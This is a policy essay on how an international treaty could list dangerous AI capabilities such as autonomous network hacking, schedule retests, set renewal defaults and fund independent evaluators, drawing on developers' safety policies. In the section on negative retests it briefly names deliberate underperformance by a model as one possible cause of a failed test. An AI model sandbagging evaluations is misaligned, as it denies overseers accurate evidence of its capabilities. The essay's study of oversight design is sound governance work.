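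Anthropic has lengthened the interval between its tests. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which includes better algorithms as well as computing power. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) gives this account in the policy's version history and says it made the change to avoid rushed tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post criticizing the change, quotes the company's complaint that the old interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". The critic considered the new rule weaker and wanted a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

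Anthropic benefits commercially from testing less often, but it had full access to its own models and still found three months too short for good work. A treaty body with less access would probably find it even harder to test well in that time.

The current policy, dated 8 July (Anthropic, 2026), replaces the testing interval with regular reports. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, observes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these reports go further than the company's usual release documents because they also assess the overall risk. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required a report to cover every model publicly available when the report came out. The July version is slightly looser and allows a cut-off date up to 30 days earlier, so a report could omit the newest model.

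A significantly more capable model would still need its own published analysis. But the rule compares models on risks from chemical and biological weapons, AI acting against human intentions, and automated AI research, and it does not mention hacking.

Other companies reassess mainly in response to events. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises a prompt update when circumstances materially change its earlier assessment, for example when it publishes the weights of a previously closed model. Meta reviews the framework itself at least once a year. According to METR, OpenAI's policy requires a new assessment when a change in how people can use a model means the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI began rewriting that policy in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

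An event-based trigger adapts better to the pace of releases, but someone has to notice the event and admit that it matters. A review at fixed intervals happens even when the developer sees no reason for one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, uses both. Developers who sign it also agree to run frequent light tests, such as automated ones, and to do a fuller assessment if these reveal a problem. This approach would suit a treaty well, but the reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, so a treaty body would need its own right to see them.

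### What international scientific bodies could supply

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research for governments. A large group of experts writes it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The group also published two short updates in October and November 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management.

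A review committee could use similar updates to identify entries that need attention. The updates would not replace a retest, because their writers summarise other people's results and do not examine particular models for a legal decision.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is slower. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its main task is to write one summary report a year, and its leaders can also update the Assembly up to twice a year. Its reports cannot prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI, which would complicate its work on an entry about hacking. The panel's strength is its broad membership. It could advise on whether a class of ability still belonged in the annex, a question that might come up once a year.

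The international network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing to a testing service. Its members ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and the third included cybersecurity tests of AI agents. They were mainly trying to agree on how to test, which a treaty body would also need to do. Britain and the United States showed that two institutes can test a new model together quickly when they tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. But China was not among the network's ten founding members, and many governments would hesitate to accept test results from a group without it.

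Together these bodies could provide a yearly scientific review, occasional updates and some shared testing, but none has the staff or the legal right to retest every leading model each quarter.

### An illustration: listing autonomous hacking

The treaty, the dates and the test results in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a state proposes to list AI systems that can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help. To qualify, a system must succeed in at least one in ten attempts, within a set computing budget.

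| Day | Step | Age of the newest test results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A state submits the proposal. One model has completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. | 20 days |
| 30 | The technical body repeats the test, gets 9 successes in 30 attempts and applies provisional controls. They lapse on day 180 unless the conference confirms them. | 5 days |
| 30 to 120 | The review committee examines the wording, the controls and possible exemptions. Governments and companies comment. | – |
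| 120 to 145 | Testers examine the strongest current models. | – |
| 165 | The conference votes to list the ability. | 20 days |
| 180 | The full listing replaces the provisional one. | 35 days |
| 525 | Testers finish another full round. | – |
| 545 | The conference votes on renewal. | 20 days |

After day 180, the technical body also updates its list of example models every 90 days.

The repeat test before day 30 matters because the original evidence is weak. A model with a true success rate of one in ten would get at least three successes in ten attempts about 7 percent of the time. It would get nine or more in thirty only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the second result makes luck a very unlikely explanation for reaching the threshold.

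The provisional controls would have to be modest, because the committee would not yet have finished its work. Developers might have to report covered models, protect the weights from theft and refrain from publishing them. Approved defenders could keep using the models to find flaws in their own software.

Governments would have 165 days to consider the proposal, almost as long as the notice required under the Stockholm Convention, but only 20 days to study the final results. They would also need a conference that could meet online at short notice, or a council that could vote on its behalf. The wait after the vote could be short because companies would already have followed the provisional controls for months.

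If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow by about 12 percent in the 20 days between the retest and the vote, and almost ninefold in the 380 days between the two full rounds of testing. An entry based on a demonstrated ability can remain valid despite that growth, but if the technical body found a model harmless, it would have to recheck that finding much sooner.

OpenAI went through a quicker version of the first stages in 2026. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed after further tests that it did. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding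 each step. The announcements were only two weeks apart, but OpenAI was testing its own model and didn't have to persuade any governments.

### If the benchmark saturates

Suppose that on day 100 a new model completes the simulated attack in all 30 attempts, and three rival models soon do the same. The test can no longer rank the strongest systems, but it can still show that they belong to the class, because the entry describes an ability and sets a minimum success rate. The proposal could go ahead, with stronger evidence that the ability was spreading.

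The technical body would need a harder test for any stricter controls, perhaps one using a network with active defenders. It should run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so governments can see how the results relate.

Preparing the harder test in advance would be better. The EU's code asks developers to define levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A treaty could similarly require the technical body to always have one test that no known model has passed, and to start work on another as soon as a model passes it.

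A treaty body could also get earlier warning by setting a level below the listed one and testing models more often once they reach it. Google added such levels to its own policy in September 2026, below its red lines for dangerous abilities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The next month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model's potential to help with weapons of mass destruction against both the lower level and the red line.

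### If a retest is negative

If a newer model fails the retest, it stays off the list of examples, but the original demonstration still supports the entry. A few failed attempts aren't enough to count as failing the retest. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail thirty times in a row about 4 percent of the time, so roughly thirty attempts is the minimum for showing convincingly that a model's success rate is below one in ten.

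A failure by the original model would be more serious. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has only about a 1 in 44,000 chance of failing thirty attempts in a row. Testers would have to look for an explanation other than chance, such as a changed version of the model, a new safeguard, deliberate underperformance or a mistake in the first test.

The treaty could allow a single 60-day extension of the provisional controls for this investigation. If nobody could reproduce the original result by then, the controls would lapse, and the proposing state could submit the entry again with better evidence. Without this limit, supporters could keep the controls on a doubtful entry in place by repeatedly asking for another test.

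### If a state refuses access

Governments might refuse to let foreign testers examine a model that their own security services use. Testers could still examine any version that is on public sale or has published weights. The treaty could presume that any other model belongs to the class if it matches listed models on public benchmarks or in training compute. The developer could overturn the presumption by allowing a test.

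G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, already applies the opposite presumption. Its policy, as METR quotes it, treats a model as below the danger threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below the threshold. The rule is convenient for a company with weaker models, but it relies on the benchmarks measuring the dangerous ability.

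Presumptions only work on models that other states know about. A government that kept a system secret, or stayed out of the treaty, would escape them. Other states could respond by restricting trade, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with countries that had not joined. This would be harder with AI, since software and remote access cross borders far more easily than tanks of refrigerant.

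### Consent and changing obligations

The first objection is that states would lose control over what they had agreed to. Under the hypothetical timetable, a technical body could restrict a country's most valuable companies before that country had voted. Finke expects governments to see an expert council with a broad remit as a limit on their sovereignty, and so to be less willing to join. Finke considers giving the council narrower questions as one remedy. A body that decided only whether a model met a written definition would have less power than one that judged the overall risk from AI.

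States could also keep a right to leave. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, based partly on how fast a rival could build a large data centre. In the example, a state that gave notice on day 30 could leave by about day 150, before the conference voted. This would keep it from being bound without its consent, but it would also let a leading AI power escape an entry aimed mainly at its own companies. Drafters could make the notice period longer than the provisional listing, but that might discourage some states from joining.

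Companies might object more to the constant changes, because they need to know months ahead what they may build and sell. However, they already change their own policies often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

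A company can choose what it changes and when, so it may reasonably expect more stability from a treaty. Keeping the class entry fixed would provide much of that stability. The technical body could also publish changes to the examples only on set dates, with a short period to adapt, except when a delay would be dangerous. Governments did something similar for shipping when they limited most safety amendments to one date every four years, but an AI list would need much shorter gaps.

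### Cost and dependence

Constant testing would be expensive, but some tests need not be. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. More detailed tests of specific dangerous capabilities take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulations with human participants may take too many resources to run for every model, so the Forum suggests using them periodically to judge the general level of risk.

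A treaty body could follow the same pattern, using quick tests for the 90-day updates and saving realistic trials for new entries and renewals. It would still have to pay for new tasks, which could cost more than a million dollars a set.

Controls would cost developers more than tests do. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing costs. Companies would have a strong reason to challenge any test result that led to similar requirements, so a cheap test might not be good enough for a contested case.

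Very few organisations could do the work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR also tests Anthropic's models. A mistake in one group's methods could therefore affect the evidence on several leading developers. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it wants.

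Evaluators also depend on developers for access, and may hesitate to publish a damaging result for fear of losing that access. OpenAI's arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and prefers reviewers whose income doesn't depend wholly on AI developers. A treaty could go further and provide for evaluators to be paid from treaty funds and have a legal right of access. It could also require two institutes, based in different countries outside the developer's home state, to reproduce any result that led to a listing.

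In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators working inside the companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has already begun working with such evaluators. If the evaluators had permanent access, a treaty body could arrange a retest without negotiating entry each time. However, the evaluators would have to share their results with foreign governments, and American law would need to allow that.

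### Who must act when the evidence expires

Opponents of an entry would have a new chance to remove it every time it came up for renewal. Finke warns that interested groups can organise their lobbying around a fixed end date. AI developers who expected restrictions to lapse could also spend the preceding months preparing to expand.

The risk that an entry lapses grows with the number of renewal votes. Suppose each vote had a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others. An entry that needed renewal every year would survive three years about 73 percent of the time. If it needed renewal every six months, that would fall to about 53 percent, even if the danger never changed. This is a good reason to recheck the evidence often but vote on the entry less often.

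Under automatic delisting, an entry disappears when its evidence expires unless states act to keep it. A developer could then get a justified entry removed by delaying a test, and a budget shortage could have the same effect. Under automatic renewal, an entry stays unless states act to remove it. The entry's supporters would then have little reason to pay for new tests, and companies could face controls long after the danger had passed.

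Supermajority voting rules make the choice of default more important. Just over a third of states could remove an entry if keeping it required a two-thirds majority, or keep it indefinitely if removing it required one. A simple majority vote at renewal would prevent a minority from deciding the outcome. The default would then matter mainly when evidence was missing or no vote took place.

It also makes sense to set different defaults for different kinds of decision. The Stockholm Convention does this already. A listed chemical stays listed until the parties change the annex, but a country's registered exemption normally expires after five years unless the conference extends it. An AI treaty could divide the burden in a similar way:

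| Decision | What happens if nobody acts | Who must bring new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional listing | It lapses | The states that want the listing |
| Class entry for a demonstrated ability | It stays until the next scheduled vote | The states that want to remove it |
| Exemption or safety clearance | It lapses | The developer or government that wants it |
| A model's place on the list of examples | It stays | The developer, if it claims the model has changed |

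The case for keeping the class entry by default is that states can remove an unnecessary entry at the next vote, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights. The case is weaker for abilities with many harmless uses, because even a year of unnecessary controls could hold back valuable work. States might reasonably choose a shorter term for those entries.

The treaty would also need a rule for tests that never take place. If a developer or its government had blocked the tests, the entry should stay on the list until they allowed access, so that they could not benefit from their own refusal. If the technical body had failed to run the tests, the entry might get one six-month extension and then lapse. This limit would protect companies from controls that nobody had justified, but it would also let hostile governments remove entries by underfunding the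 body. Its testing budget would therefore have to come from fixed contributions that no single state could withhold.
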